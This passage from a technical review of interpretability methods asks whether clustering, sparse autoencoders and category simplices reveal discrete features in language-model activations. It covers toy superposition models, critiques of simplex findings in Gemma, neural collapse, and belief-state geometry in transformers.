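Three on/off features have eight combinations but only seven distinct activations, because "all on" and "none on" both fall at the center. The activation for each pair of features lies directly opposite the activation for the remaining feature, so the other six activations form a regular hexagon around the center.

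K-means with k = 7 explains 100% of the variance, but each cluster represents a combination of features, such as "1 and 2 on, 3 off". Activations with feature 1 on are spread over the clusters for 1 alone, 1 with 2, and 1 with 3, and over part of the central cluster, so no single cluster represents feature 1. Elhage and colleagues similarly describe "cat" and "car" as features but "cat+car" as a mixture of features.

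Setting k = 3 doesn't recover the three features. If each feature is on half the time, the best three clusters explain 62.5% of the variance. Each cluster combines two neighbouring corners of the hexagon, one where a single feature is on and one where two are on. One cluster also includes the centre. Each centroid points 30° away from the nearest feature direction.

The confusion is less visible when features are rare. If each of the three features is on 5% of the time, k-means with k = 4 explains 95% of the variance, with one cluster for inputs with no active features and one for each feature. This works because few inputs have two active features, and those that do join the cluster for one of the two. But with 60 features that are each on 5% of the time, an average of three are on at once, and only about 15% of inputs have exactly one.

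If n on/off features form a regular simplex in n − 1 dimensions, they produce 2ⁿ − 1 distinct activations, or 1,023 for ten features. The toy models' readout, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), needs only ten outputs, one per feature. The results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues imply that, with a suitable bias, this readout identifies which features are on unless all of them are on. The network can therefore recover individual features in one step from activations that k-means would divide into about a thousand groups.

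### Three clusters in a filled triangle

The mixtures leave no gaps anywhere in the triangle. Dettmann and Roychowdhury (2015), in *Quantization for uniform distributions on equilateral triangles*, worked out what an ideal k-means does with them. For k = 3, it cuts the triangle along lines from the centre to the midpoints of the sides, which gives each corner a kite-shaped piece. The centroids lie 5/12 of the way from the centre to the corners. In a triangle of side 1, the error falls from 1/12 to 11/432, so the clusters explain

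1 − (11/432)/(1/12) = 25/36 ≈ 69%.

The centroid nearest w₁ is at (5/12)w₁. This point could equally represent feature 1 at strength 5/12 or a mixture of 61% feature 1 and 19% of each of the other two features.

Two common ways of choosing k, looking for an elbow and checking stability, would both favour three clusters here because the triangle has three corners. The solutions that Dettmann and Roychowdhury give explain 36% of the variance for k = 2, 69% for k = 3 and 75% for k = 4, so an analyst looking for an elbow would stop at three. The best solution is also unique for k = 3, whereas k = 2 and k = 4 each have three equally good solutions, related by the triangle's symmetry. By the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, k-means is therefore stable at k = 3, while at k = 2 and k = 4 the result can change from sample to sample.

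### Telling the cases apart

With k = 3, the centroids lie in the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ whether the data are points, rays or mixtures. Their lengths differ between the three cases, but a researcher who doesn't know the scale can't use this to tell the cases apart. For example, mixtures filling a triangle 12/5 times as large would have the same centroids as the three points.

Explained variance doesn't separate the cases either once the points are noisy. For example, if each group in case A evenly fills a disc of radius 0.82 around its corner, the discs don't touch, but the three clusters explain 75% of the variance, the same as for the rays. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at places where only some of the cases have activations.

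| Case | Between two corners | From the centre to a corner | At the sum of two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Points | Empty | Only the corner | Empty |
| B. Rays | Empty | Evenly filled | Empty |
| C. On/off features | Empty | Only the two ends | Occupied |
| D. Mixtures | Evenly filled | Evenly filled | Empty |

An empty edge rules out an even spread of mixtures, but it doesn't establish that there are separate groups. The rays meet at the centre, so we also have to check how the points are spread along each ray.

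Projecting the members of two clusters onto the line between their centroids can create a false gap here, as it can for the dip test. In the filled triangle, the projected density is a third lower in the middle than at the peaks, because the remaining cluster contains the points above the middle. A narrow strip around the edge that includes points from every cluster shows no dip. In a real layer, noise in hundreds of other dimensions would leave such a strip almost empty, so researchers would first have to project the activations onto the triangle's plane.

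Checking whether each pair lies at the sum of its two features requires labels as well as positions, because the hexagon looks the same if −w₁, −w₂ and −w₃ are treated as the single features and the other three corners as their pairs. If features are on less than half the time, single features are more common than pairs, which suggests which corners are the single features. Otherwise, the researcher has to know which inputs contain both properties and check that their activations lie at the sum.

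Engels, Michaud and colleagues use a related criterion in *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear* (2025). They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are either independent or never occur together. The points and rays split into three features that never occur together, but the filled triangle doesn't split. Superposition creates a difficulty with the on/off features. The three features are independent of each other but share two dimensions, so no choice of two axes makes the coordinates of the activations independent.

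### What a sparse autoencoder finds

*SplInterp* (2025) describes k-means as an autoencoder whose code only selects a cluster, and SAEs as a generalisation of it. Each pattern of active latents in an SAE defines a region, so three latents allow up to eight regions. Within a region, the reconstruction can vary with the activation instead of staying at a centroid.

Three SAE latents in the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ reconstruct every activation exactly for both the points and the rays, with at most one latent active at a time. On the rays, an SAE can therefore explain 100% of the variance, compared with 75% for k-means, and it needs no extra latent for weak activations.

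Three latents can also reconstruct the mixtures exactly. If latent i has the activation

zᵢ = 1/3 + (2/3)wᵢ·h,

the three values are the barycentric coordinates of h. Explained variance is 100% for both rays and mixtures, but nearly every mixture activates all three latents. A larger dictionary can reduce this number by placing latents in many directions around the centre, so that each point needs only one or two. It would then be tiling the triangle, much as k-means does.

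With these on/off features, an SAE can also learn the combinations that k-means finds. Suppose it has six latents, one for each corner v of the hexagon, with activations ReLU(2v·h − 1). Each corner activates only its own latent, at strength 1, and the reconstruction is exact. If the latents instead represent single features, a pair needs two active latents, which increases the sparsity penalty. A standard ReLU encoder also can't reconstruct both single features and pairs exactly with these latents. For example, if it reconstructs single features correctly using zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h), it reconstructs pairs at half their length.

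The LessWrong post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* reports a similar result from training SAEs. A toy network compressed two colours and two shapes into two dimensions, and every input had one colour and one shape. The SAEs mostly learned directions for colour-shape pairs. Representing two features of strength A takes a total activation of 2A with separate latents, but only √2A with one latent for the pair. Commenters pointed out that the SAE's training data doesn't indicate which directions the experimenters regard as the true features. When 75% of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, the SAEs found the single features more often, but still not reliably.

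A dictionary of limited size can't have a latent for every combination of many features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare a latent for a combination to the word "sidewalktree", coined by someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. The word is convenient until they need to describe a tree on its own. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best sparse dictionaries recover the most common single features first and add rarer ones as they grow. They also trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models. About 70% of the features found by the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents also appeared in all the larger ones, up to 131,072 latents.

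Their theory doesn't cover our on/off features. It assumes that small sets of directions can't cancel out, but w₁, w₂ and w₃ do. The proof that the dictionary is unique also requires feature strengths that vary freely, since fixed strengths allow a separate latent for each combination of features. And no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together.

Training may also miss the best dictionary. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with known features, some nested within others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full set of features. The median cosine between a true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.5–0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. Near-perfect reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features.

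### Colour pairs in Gemma-2-2B

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) tested whether finer clusters eventually isolate single features in a real language model. The method centres activations, scales them to unit length and processes them one at a time. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example if it is within a threshold distance, and otherwise becomes a new stored example. A smaller threshold therefore gives more regions.

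Each prompt was a number, a colour in brackets and a different colour, as in "40 (blue) red". Rumbelow used red, blue and yellow, with 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. She compared the regions with known labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Regions | Agreement with colour pair | Agreement with final colour |
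|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With three regions, the partition matched the final colour exactly. Finer partitions separated the colour pairs, and a further search found a threshold that gave six regions, one for each pair. No threshold grouped "blue in brackets" into one region across different final colours. With 29 regions, the method split individual pairs, and without the known labels, there would be no way to tell that this was too many.

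In another version, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse partition had one region for red and one for blue, and the finer partition split each by whether the bracketed colour was yellow, so yellow never had a region of its own. Rumbelow's explanation is that coarse regions group activations that share their most heavily weighted feature. Finer regions split those groups by features with progressively less weight, and the number of regions multiplies with each split.

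An activation's distances to the regions contained more information than the region it fell in. In the three-region partition, the nearest region always corresponded to the final colour, the next nearest to the colour in brackets, and the farthest to the colour missing from the prompt.

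## Why a simplex of category averages proves little

Researchers can also start from categories people already use, such as mammals, birds and fish, instead of letting an algorithm choose the groups. They compute one vector for each category and look at the shape the vectors form. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) found simplices with one category at each corner. However, random groups of words form almost the same shape, so a simplex alone is poor evidence that a model has categories.

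### One vector for each category

Park and colleagues studied the last step of a language model. Each token y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y), and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of this vector with the final activation λ(x) for the text x:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, has about 256,000 output vectors of 2,048 numbers each. These are weights, not activations.

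The angles between output vectors depend on the choice of coordinates, because we can stretch the output vectors and shrink the activations to match without changing any probability. Park and colleagues look for coordinates in which properties that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are at right angles. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product. To estimate it, they whiten the output vectors, which means subtracting their mean and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary has a variance of 1 in every direction:

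g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ).

A vector ℓ for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. Adding αℓ to the activation changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by αℓ·(g(dog) − g(cat)). This change must be zero, so all animal words must have the same dot product with ℓ. All other words should have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of ℓ so that animal words project onto its tip.

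They prove two results about such vectors. The first concerns hierarchy. The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The other result is that k mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. For example, if the vector for "bird" lay halfway between those for "mammal" and "fish", its score would always be the average of theirs, so "bird" could never be the most likely of the three. The theorem assumes that the model can express every mixture of the categories, so it doesn't predict gaps between activations.

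To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each concept had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words have a high average and little spread. In plots, words for mammals, birds and fish lay near the corners of a triangle, and the differences between child and parent vectors were nearly orthogonal to the differences one level up. The 2025 version of the paper added LLaMA-3 and described categories as polytopes. A polytope here is the shape that the category vectors span, so any set of categories has one by definition.

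The method covers only the final layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player.

### Random words form the same triangle

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis on groups that should not have this structure. One set contained words for six emotions, including joy and sadness. Another had five groups of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". They also replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones. The plots again showed simplices and near-orthogonal vectors.

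Forming a simplex is easy. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in 2,048 dimensions up to 2,049 points form a simplex unless one of them lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. Even with more points than that, all of them will usually be corners of the shape they span. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem implying that it would take more than 10³⁰⁰ random points before we should expect one to fall inside that shape.

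High dimensions also make the simplex nearly regular. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length one add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. We can choose the axes so that the vector's cosine with some fixed direction is one of these coordinates. Its typical size is therefore

1/√d,

or 0.022 for d = 2,048, which is about 1.3° away from a right angle. Vectors of equal length at nearly right angles to each other form a nearly regular simplex, like those in the toy models.

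Whitening strengthens the effect. For independent random vectors with variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components, the typical cosine is about

√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ = 1/√PR,

where PR is the participation ratio. Whitening makes all the variances equal and so raises PR to its maximum, d. If PR was 50 beforehand, the typical cosine falls from 0.14 to 0.022.

The plots look convincing because each word helps to determine the position of its own corner. Suppose that whitened output vectors behave like random noise in d dimensions, with variance 1 in each. The average of n such vectors has a length of about √(d/n), which is 4.5 for n = 100. Because each word makes up a hundredth of its group's average, the group's words project onto that average at about 4.5, with a spread of 1, while words from other groups project at about 0. Three random groups therefore look like three clusters at the corners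 of a triangle, whose sides typically differ by about 2%. New words assigned to the same groups would land near the centre.

Real categories can still differ from random ones in the size of the simplex. If the words in a group share a component of length s, their average has length about √(s² + d/n). One reader of the objection drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and found simplices whose corners were closer to the centre than the corners for animals. This suggests that animal words share something, but the shape alone does not show it.

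Cutting a continuous range into groups gives a similar triangle. Suppose a property such as size varies evenly along one whitened direction, and we average the activations for 100 small, 100 medium and 100 large things. Without noise, the averages would lie on a line, at about −1.15, 0 and 1.15. Noise in the other dimensions turns this line into an almost equilateral triangle with sides of about 6.5, 6.5 and 6.8, even though the property has no categories.

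### Shared words make parents and children orthogonal

The orthogonality between ℓ_animal and the refinement for "mammal", ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, needs a different explanation. If ℓ_mammal and ℓ_animal were unrelated, they would be at right angles, and the refinement would point partly away from ℓ_animal. With equal lengths for ℓ_mammal and ℓ_animal, the cosine between the refinement and ℓ_animal would be −0.71 instead of 0.

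But "animal" and "mammal" also share words. Suppose that all words have output vectors of length one at right angles to each other. Let p be the average of N words in a parent category, and c the average of n of those words. Each shared word contributes 1/(nN) to the dot product, so

p·c = n · 1/(nN) = 1/N = p·p.

Therefore p·(c − p) = 0, whatever the words mean. For example, the average of an invented category of three tokens is exactly orthogonal to the difference between any one of those tokens and that average. The cosine between parent and child is √(n/N), so a child with a quarter of its parent's words has a cosine of 0.5 with it. This dependence on category size alone would make a hierarchy visible in a table of cosines between categories.

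Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones in an online reply. When each concept was paired with a random parent, the cosines were no longer near zero. This rules out the possibility that parents and children are unrelated directions, but the orthogonality could still come from shared words. Park and colleagues therefore also shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, which removes any connection to meaning but keeps the same words in each category, and the orthogonality remained.

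They then estimated each vector from its own sample of the category's words, so that a child's sample was no longer fully contained in its parent's. The shuffled vectors were no longer orthogonal, while the original ones stayed nearly so. This is better evidence that meaning matters, although the samples may still overlap. If each is a random 70% of its category's words, and a child has a quarter of its parent's words, the calculation above gives a cosine of about −0.16 for shuffled vectors. With no shared words, it would be about −0.45, so fully separate samples would give a clearer test.

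Some of the remaining orthogonality is automatic. If p is the average of all the parent's words and the children divide those words among themselves, the differences between the children's averages and p sum to zero when weighted by size. The weighted average of their dot products with p must therefore also be zero, whatever the vectors are. For plain averages, only the spread of these dot products around zero is informative.

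Park also objected to the comparison of joy and sadness. Golechha and colleagues had plotted joy words against the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, without estimating a vector for joy. The plot therefore couldn't show whether the vectors for joy and sadness were orthogonal.

### Testing words that did not set the corners

Park and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from another test in the same paper. They estimated each WordNet concept's vector from 80% of its words and projected the other 20% onto it. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, on a scale where 1 is the tip of the vector. If the vector were the plain average of 50 random words, new words would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. This result indicates that words in a category share a component, which a later readout could use.

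The word lists included plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, so a random split can put "dog" in one part and "dogs" in the other. Even a meaningless group could then pass the test to some extent, because different forms of a word tend to have similar vectors. Keeping all forms of a word in the same part would prevent this. The published comparison also shows averages and their standard errors, not the spread of individual words, so we can't tell from it whether there is a gap between animal words and other words or whether some words lie in between.

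### Neural collapse

Image classifiers provide a better example of a simplex with discrete categories. As Hu and colleagues recount, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported an effect in 2020 that they called neural collapse. When training continues after the network already classifies its training data correctly, the final-layer activations within each class move closer to their average, and the class averages approach the corners of a regular simplex.

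This shrinking spread is the evidence for discreteness. Random groups of words also have averages that form a nearly regular simplex, but the words themselves remain widely scattered. For k groups of n whitened random vectors, the group averages explain about

(k − 1)/(kn − 1)

of the variance, or 0.7% for three groups of 100. Under complete neural collapse they explain 100%, and there are no activations between the corners.

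| Test | Three random groups of 100 words | Words with a common component | Complete neural collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the averages form a triangle? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do new members project near their corner? | No, near the centre | Yes, if the component is strong | Yes, if they collapse too |
| How much variance do the averages explain? | 0.7% | Depends on the component | 100% |
| Is the space between the corners empty? | Not in general | Not necessarily | Yes |

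Collapse on the training data doesn't guarantee collapse on new inputs. A network that had memorised arbitrary labels could also group its training examples tightly, so the spread should be measured on images that weren't used in training. The categories also come from the training labels, which specify which images belong together.

Language models have a different task because many texts allow several next words, so the training target is often a mixture of tokens rather than a single class. Gemma-2B also has far too many tokens for a regular simplex, since 256,000 corners would need 255,999 dimensions. Hu and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds related geometry in next-token prediction by treating it as classification with soft labels. This geometry does not require activations to gather at the corners.

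### Departures from a regular simplex

Unrelated groups already form a nearly regular simplex, so the informative part is which corners are closer together than chance would predict. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Language Representations Interact* for four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using single-token translations and the same whitening step. The four languages in each family formed a shape like a tetrahedron, with more similar languages closer together.

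Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can make directions nearly orthogonal, so they focus on the exceptions. Some exceptions among the directions between languages follow from the geometry. In a regular simplex, the English–French and English–German directions have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a corner, while English–French and German–Spanish are at right angles. Larger overlaps between pairs that share no language, or unequal sides in the tetrahedron, are more informative.

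The paper reports no comparison between the tetrahedra and those of random word groups. Shared spelling could also make the averages for two languages more similar, because a string that occurs in both can be the same token. If two lists of 100 otherwise unrelated tokens have ten in common, their averages have a cosine of about 0.1, well above the typical 0.022. Removing shared tokens and then shuffling the remaining words between languages would separate this effect from other similarities.

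Other evidence in the paper does not depend on the tetrahedra. Final activations from French and Spanish Wikipedia texts separated along directions involving either language, but overlapped along unrelated ones such as male–female. Adding a language direction to the activation changed the log-odds of words in the expected way, but gave only limited control over the generated text. These results support the idea that language can be read from the activations, but they don't show whether there are gaps between the activations for different languages.

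Hierarchies can arise from word co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. For a small tree of organisms, they modelled this with a similarity of

f(t) = 1.967 e^(−1.235t)

between words t steps apart. Relative to a word's similarity with itself, this gives 0.29 for a parent and child such as "animal" and "bird", 0.085 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.007 for "bird" and "flower". The vectors for "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" therefore form an almost regular tetrahedron, with sides that differ by only about 4%. The hierarchy is contained in that small difference.

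Nava and Wyart proved that, in an idealised binary tree, the main directions of variation separate broad branches before finer ones. In the organism example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. They tested this on 15-word trees from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each root word. The main directions matched the theory much better than after shuffling the words among the vectors. This held for word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word from co-occurrence, and for Gemma-2B's output vectors.

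The shuffled comparison shows that the hierarchy is more than an effect of high dimensions. But vectors built only from the formula above reproduced the near-orthogonality of parents and children that Park and colleagues had reported, so the model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce this pattern. Nava and Wyart give the same explanation for discrete properties such as gender and continuous ones such as the season of the year, so we can't infer from an orderly arrangement of words whether a discrete or a continuous property produced it.

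Hu and colleagues found that different models also arrange concepts similarly. They took about 300 words in fixed prompts, computed the similarity between every pair of words in each of 23 models, and compared the resulting tables between models. The comparison score is 1 if two tables are identical apart from scale. If the words had independent random directions in each model, the score would be about 0, even though the words would form a nearly regular simplex in both models. The score was above 0.7 at matching depths for most of the model pairs they plotted.

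The agreement was significantly lower after scrambling which words appeared in which prompts. It was also significantly lower between language models and word2vec or GloVe, which are both based on word co-occurrence. The language models therefore share some structure that these simple word vectors lack. That structure could still come from richer patterns in text, since word2vec and GloVe give each word the same vector in every context. Two models that placed the words along the same continuous ranges would also agree, because the score compares similarities without checking for gaps between groups of words.

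## When the corners are discrete and the points are not

Under complete neural collapse, every activation lies at a corner of a simplex. Activations can also fill the space between the corners while the corners still represent discrete categories. This can happen when a network has to infer a hidden state and therefore tracks the probability of each possible state. With three possible states, the probabilities are the barycentric coordinates of a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

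### One Bayesian update with three states

A hidden Markov model emits tokens while moving at random between hidden states. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and these probabilities make up a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained on such tokens would represent these belief states.

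Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. With the settings Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a token. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85, state 2 emits B with the same probability, and state 3 does so with C. In each state, the other two tokens have probability 0.075 each.

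At the start, all three states are equally likely. A first token A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the observer updates as follows:

1. Allow for a move. State 1 now has probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and the other two have 0.11375 each.
2. Multiply each probability by the chance that the state emits B. This gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085.
3. Divide by the sum, 0.1632, so that the probabilities add up to one again. The new belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

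Each token shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller triangle nearer one corner. Applying the tokens in every possible order produces a fractal. Three hidden states therefore produce infinitely many beliefs, none of them at a corner. Even an endless run of A's raises the probability of state 1 to only 98.9%.

### The predicted fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next Mess3 token. They recorded the final residual stream for all possible inputs and fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs an ideal observer would hold. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

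The target shape came from the labels, as with any probe, so the controls matter. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

Mess3 alone can't show that the network represents beliefs and not just next-token predictions. If state 1 has probability b₁, the chance that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659b₁, and the same formula holds for the other states and tokens. The predictions therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs. To separate the two, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the represented beliefs matched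 distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This geometry appeared only when they joined the activations from all layers, so clustering one layer would have missed it. They did not test whether the network makes its predictions by updating these beliefs.

Bayesian updating processes tokens in order, whereas attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) refined the prediction by deriving the geometry that results from this restriction. A July 2025 progress report by Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, shows activations after the first attention layer that roughly match it. The report also describes processes that no finite hidden Markov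 model can generate. Beliefs about these processes can fill a disc, which has no corners, and networks trained on the processes learned these rounded shapes.

In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a network on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings, so the network had to infer both the process and its current state. A belief about both consists of six probabilities, which vary in five dimensions, although the next-token predictions vary in only two. A linear map recovered the beliefs on new inputs with an R² of about 0.985. An untrained network already gave an R² of about 0.45, so a moderately good fit is not evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs.

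### Where k-means puts its borders

Suppose we run k-means with k = 3 on activations that reproduce the Mess3 triangle without distortion. By symmetry, the cluster borders fall where two states are equally likely, so each cluster contains the contexts in which the same state is most likely. The cluster labels are reasonable guesses at the hidden state, but nothing changes abruptly at the borders. With a belief of (0.51, 0.47, 0.02), the next token has a 45% probability of being A and 42% of being B. With (0.47, 0.51, 0.02), just across the border, these probabilities are swapped. A belief of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is in the same cluster as the first belief but gives A a probability of 76%.

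Contexts near the borders are also common. After a long run of A's, a single B lowers the probability of state 1 from 98.9% to 57%, and a token other than A follows such a run about 23% of the time.

The activations cluster more tightly around the corners when the tokens are more informative about the hidden state. If each state emitted its most likely token with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3, even an endless run of A's would raise the probability of state 1 to only 73%. Most beliefs would then form a single cluster around the centre, even though the hidden states would still be discrete.

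Points can also crowd closer to the corners over the course of a text. Ray and colleagues give the example of an observer working out which of two biased coins someone is flipping. If the coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, the first flip raises the observer's probability for one coin to only 60%. After 100 flips, the observer gives the correct coin a probability above 90% in about 94% of sequences. Activations from late in the sequences would form two clear clusters, and those from early on would lie between them.

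Some processes produce separate clusters of activations, but the clusters need not correspond to hidden states. Ray and colleagues describe a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit, and can start at any point in this cycle. It has three hidden states but seven possible beliefs about the current state: three certainties, complete ignorance at the start, and three kinds of partial knowledge. K-means with k = 7 could find all seven, and each cluster would represent one belief about the position in the cycle. An observer is certain of the position after at most three tokens, so almost all activations from long texts would fall in the three clusters for certainty.

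Real text has many hidden variables at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would have taken 242 dimensions, but the activations settled into about ten, with two for each process in its own orthogonal subspace. K-means on the full activations would cluster on all five processes at once, so an analyst would have to find each process's subspace first to see its shape. This may be harder in pretrained language models, where *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports that the subspaces of different variables overlap and are not orthogonal.

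### Beliefs in more natural settings

A pretrained language model can also represent beliefs about continuous quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activations formed a smooth curve.

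A linear classifier assigned activations to the nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. The researchers chose those nine values, so the high accuracy does not show that the model has nine categories. The classifier's direction for a mean of 350 could also be interpolated from those for nearby means, which we would not expect if the categories were unrelated. Steering an activation halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 made the model predict numbers with too large a spread, while steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

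Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested belief tracking with a discrete variable whose true value was known. Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 per token and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on this text.

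A linear map from the new model's activations to the ideal observer's beliefs had an R² of 0.49. For a control model trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from identifying the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 came from learning the ring.

Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight states, and the averages formed a ring in the correct order. This could have been an artefact, because activations just after a switch still contain traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components, but a circle in the correct order still explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The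 effect is modest, since the average over all orders is always 2/7 (29%), but the correct order did not stand out in either of the control models.

### Searching for simplices in Gemma-2-9B

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden variable. Levinson searched for belief simplices in Gemma-2-9B without knowing which variables the model might track.

1. Take the directions of the 16,384 latents in an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 20.
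2. Divide the directions into 512 groups, and separately into 768 groups, with k-subspace clustering. This works like k-means but replaces each centroid with a low-dimensional subspace. It assigns each direction to the subspace it lies closest to, refits the subspaces and repeats.
3. For each group that spans enough dimensions, run web text through the model and rebuild the part of each activation that comes from the group's latents, using only tokens where at least one of them is active.
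4. Fit simplices with two to seven corners to these partial activations using AANet, the neural version of archetypal analysis, and keep groups with an elbow at three or more corners.

K-subspace clustering suits this search better than k-means, which tends to separate directions that share a subspace, such as the corners of a triangle in the toy models. But directions alone may not be enough to find the right groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. Grouping the latents by the similarity of their directions did not recover the three groups, but using statistics on which latents were active together did.

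In Levinson's test on a small transformer with five known processes, R² averaged 0.61 but ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Three of the processes were versions of Mess3, and the method correctly found three corners for each. The beliefs of the other two fill discs, which have no corners, so for these the test validates the search for subspaces but not the search for corners. The results come from the best of many settings, and a real model offers no true beliefs to compare the settings against.

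In Gemma-2-9B, 13 groups passed the screen, with 4 to 26 latents each. Eleven had three corners and two had four. For comparison, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and three of these random groups also passed.

The fitted simplices could be a by-product of the SAE. About 68 of its 16,384 latents are active on a typical token. If they were active independently and equally often, about 95% of the tokens used for a group of 26 latents would activate only one of them. The partial activations would then lie on separate rays, like the features that occur one at a time in the triangle example, and AANet could fit a simplex to the ends of the rays.

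### Testing for tiling

Levinson's main concern was tiling, in which each latent covers its own region of some variable and the group looks like a simplex without representing a mixture. In that case, the best single latent should predict the model's output as well as the barycentric coordinates, which give the position in the simplex, do together. If the model represents a mixture, the coordinates together should predict the output better than any single latent does.

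To test this, Levinson selected the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most across the samples for a group. For each token, Levinson fitted one linear model to predict the log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and a separate one for each latent. Levinson then compared the predictions from the coordinates with those from the best latent on held-out samples, separately for activations near the corners and in the interior.

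| Groups | Tokens predicted better by the coordinates, near corners | The same, in the interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| 512_229 | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| 512_471 | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
| 512_504 | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| 768_596 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Other eight real groups | 0–20% | 0–16% | 0.118–0.356 (seven tested) |
| Three random groups | 0–22% | 0% | 0.150–0.358 |

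Five real groups passed at least one test. Three passed near the corners and four in the interior, with two passing both. No random group passed either test. According to the caption of Levinson's results table, one random group passed in the interior, but the table's rows list p = 1.00 for all three, and Levinson also writes in the main text that none passed.

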